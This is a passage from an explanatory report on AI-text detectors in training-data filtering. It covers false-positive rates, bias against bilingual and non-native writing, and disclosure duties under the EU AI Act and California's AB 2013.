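Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of the agency's supposedly human biographies as AI-generated. The estimated true share is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.80, or about 6%. This correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is really 0.90, the estimated share is zero, and all the flags could be false alarms.

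The correction applies only to the total, so it cannot tell the agency which biographies are generated. Out of 1,000 biographies, about 62 would be generated, and the detector would flag 53 of them along with 47 written by people, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong. A detector score can still damage someone's reputation. Visokay and colleagues report that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged almost all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the matter was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote their paper.

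Error rates from older tests can also be badly out of date. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) used Binoculars, an open detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It combined the detector's scores for 15 pages per website, and wrongly classified only 0.12% of human-written sites as mostly generated. But the same method missed every site written by five of the nine 2026 models it was tested on, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

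A commercial detector from Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in the same study, half of them generated and half from 2014. But checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Short texts are also harder to detect. In one test that He and colleagues cite, Binoculars missed 4% of generated texts that were 256 tokens long and 20% of those that were 128 tokens long, and many biographies are even shorter.

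### Filtering can remove people's own writing

A developer may want to remove generated text before training, now that about a quarter of web pages contain some. But if the detector wrongly flags one group's writing more often than others', the filter will reduce that group's share of the data and create a new skew.

In the 2023 paper *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of common words.

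Those detectors are now several years old, but the rate at which detectors wrongly flag human writing still differs widely between kinds of text. Visokay and colleagues ran an open detector from Pangram on web pages from before 2022, when almost all text was written by humans. They set it to flag about 1% of human text in a standard test. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

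Suppose the agency has 900 human-written biographies from English-only pages and 100 from bilingual ones. A filter with those error rates would keep about 860 of the English-only biographies and 72 of the bilingual ones, so the bilingual share would fall from 10% to 7.7%. If many of the male nurses in the data worked for bilingual clinics, the filter could widen the gap the agency was trying to close.

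Bilingual pages aren't necessarily written by non-native speakers, and the errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. Pangram's commercial detector wrongly flagged only two of 20,100 older pages in the same study, so a better detector could avoid most of this loss. Neither this study nor the one by He and colleagues sorted texts by the writer's first language. Before using any detector as a filter, a developer should therefore compare its false alarms across groups, preferably on text from before 2022.

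### What developers have to disclose

New laws require developers to reveal some of this information. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and a grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that providers that do not comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

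The marks should gradually make generated text and pictures easier to find in a crawl. But according to the law firm Cobalt, content already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, and that includes everything generated and put online in the first few years of these tools. The Act also exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so a biography that a chatbot lightly edited may carry no mark. Companies can choose their own methods within the rules. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

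The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for it has a section on synthetic data. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The regulation that created the grace period for marking did not change these dates, but it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools.

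California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). One topic is whether they used synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, expected a decision later in the year (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

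An outside auditor can use these summaries to find out whether a model learned from synthetic data, and perhaps which generator produced it. The auditor could then test that generator for the same skew. But neither law requires developers to publish the examples, the prompts behind them or how many of the nurses are men, so the summaries are not enough for retraining or attribution. The agency's classifier would probably fall outside both laws, because it is neither a general-purpose model nor a generative system open to the public. An auditor would have to ask the agency for its 20,000 biographies and a record of which ones a generator wrote.
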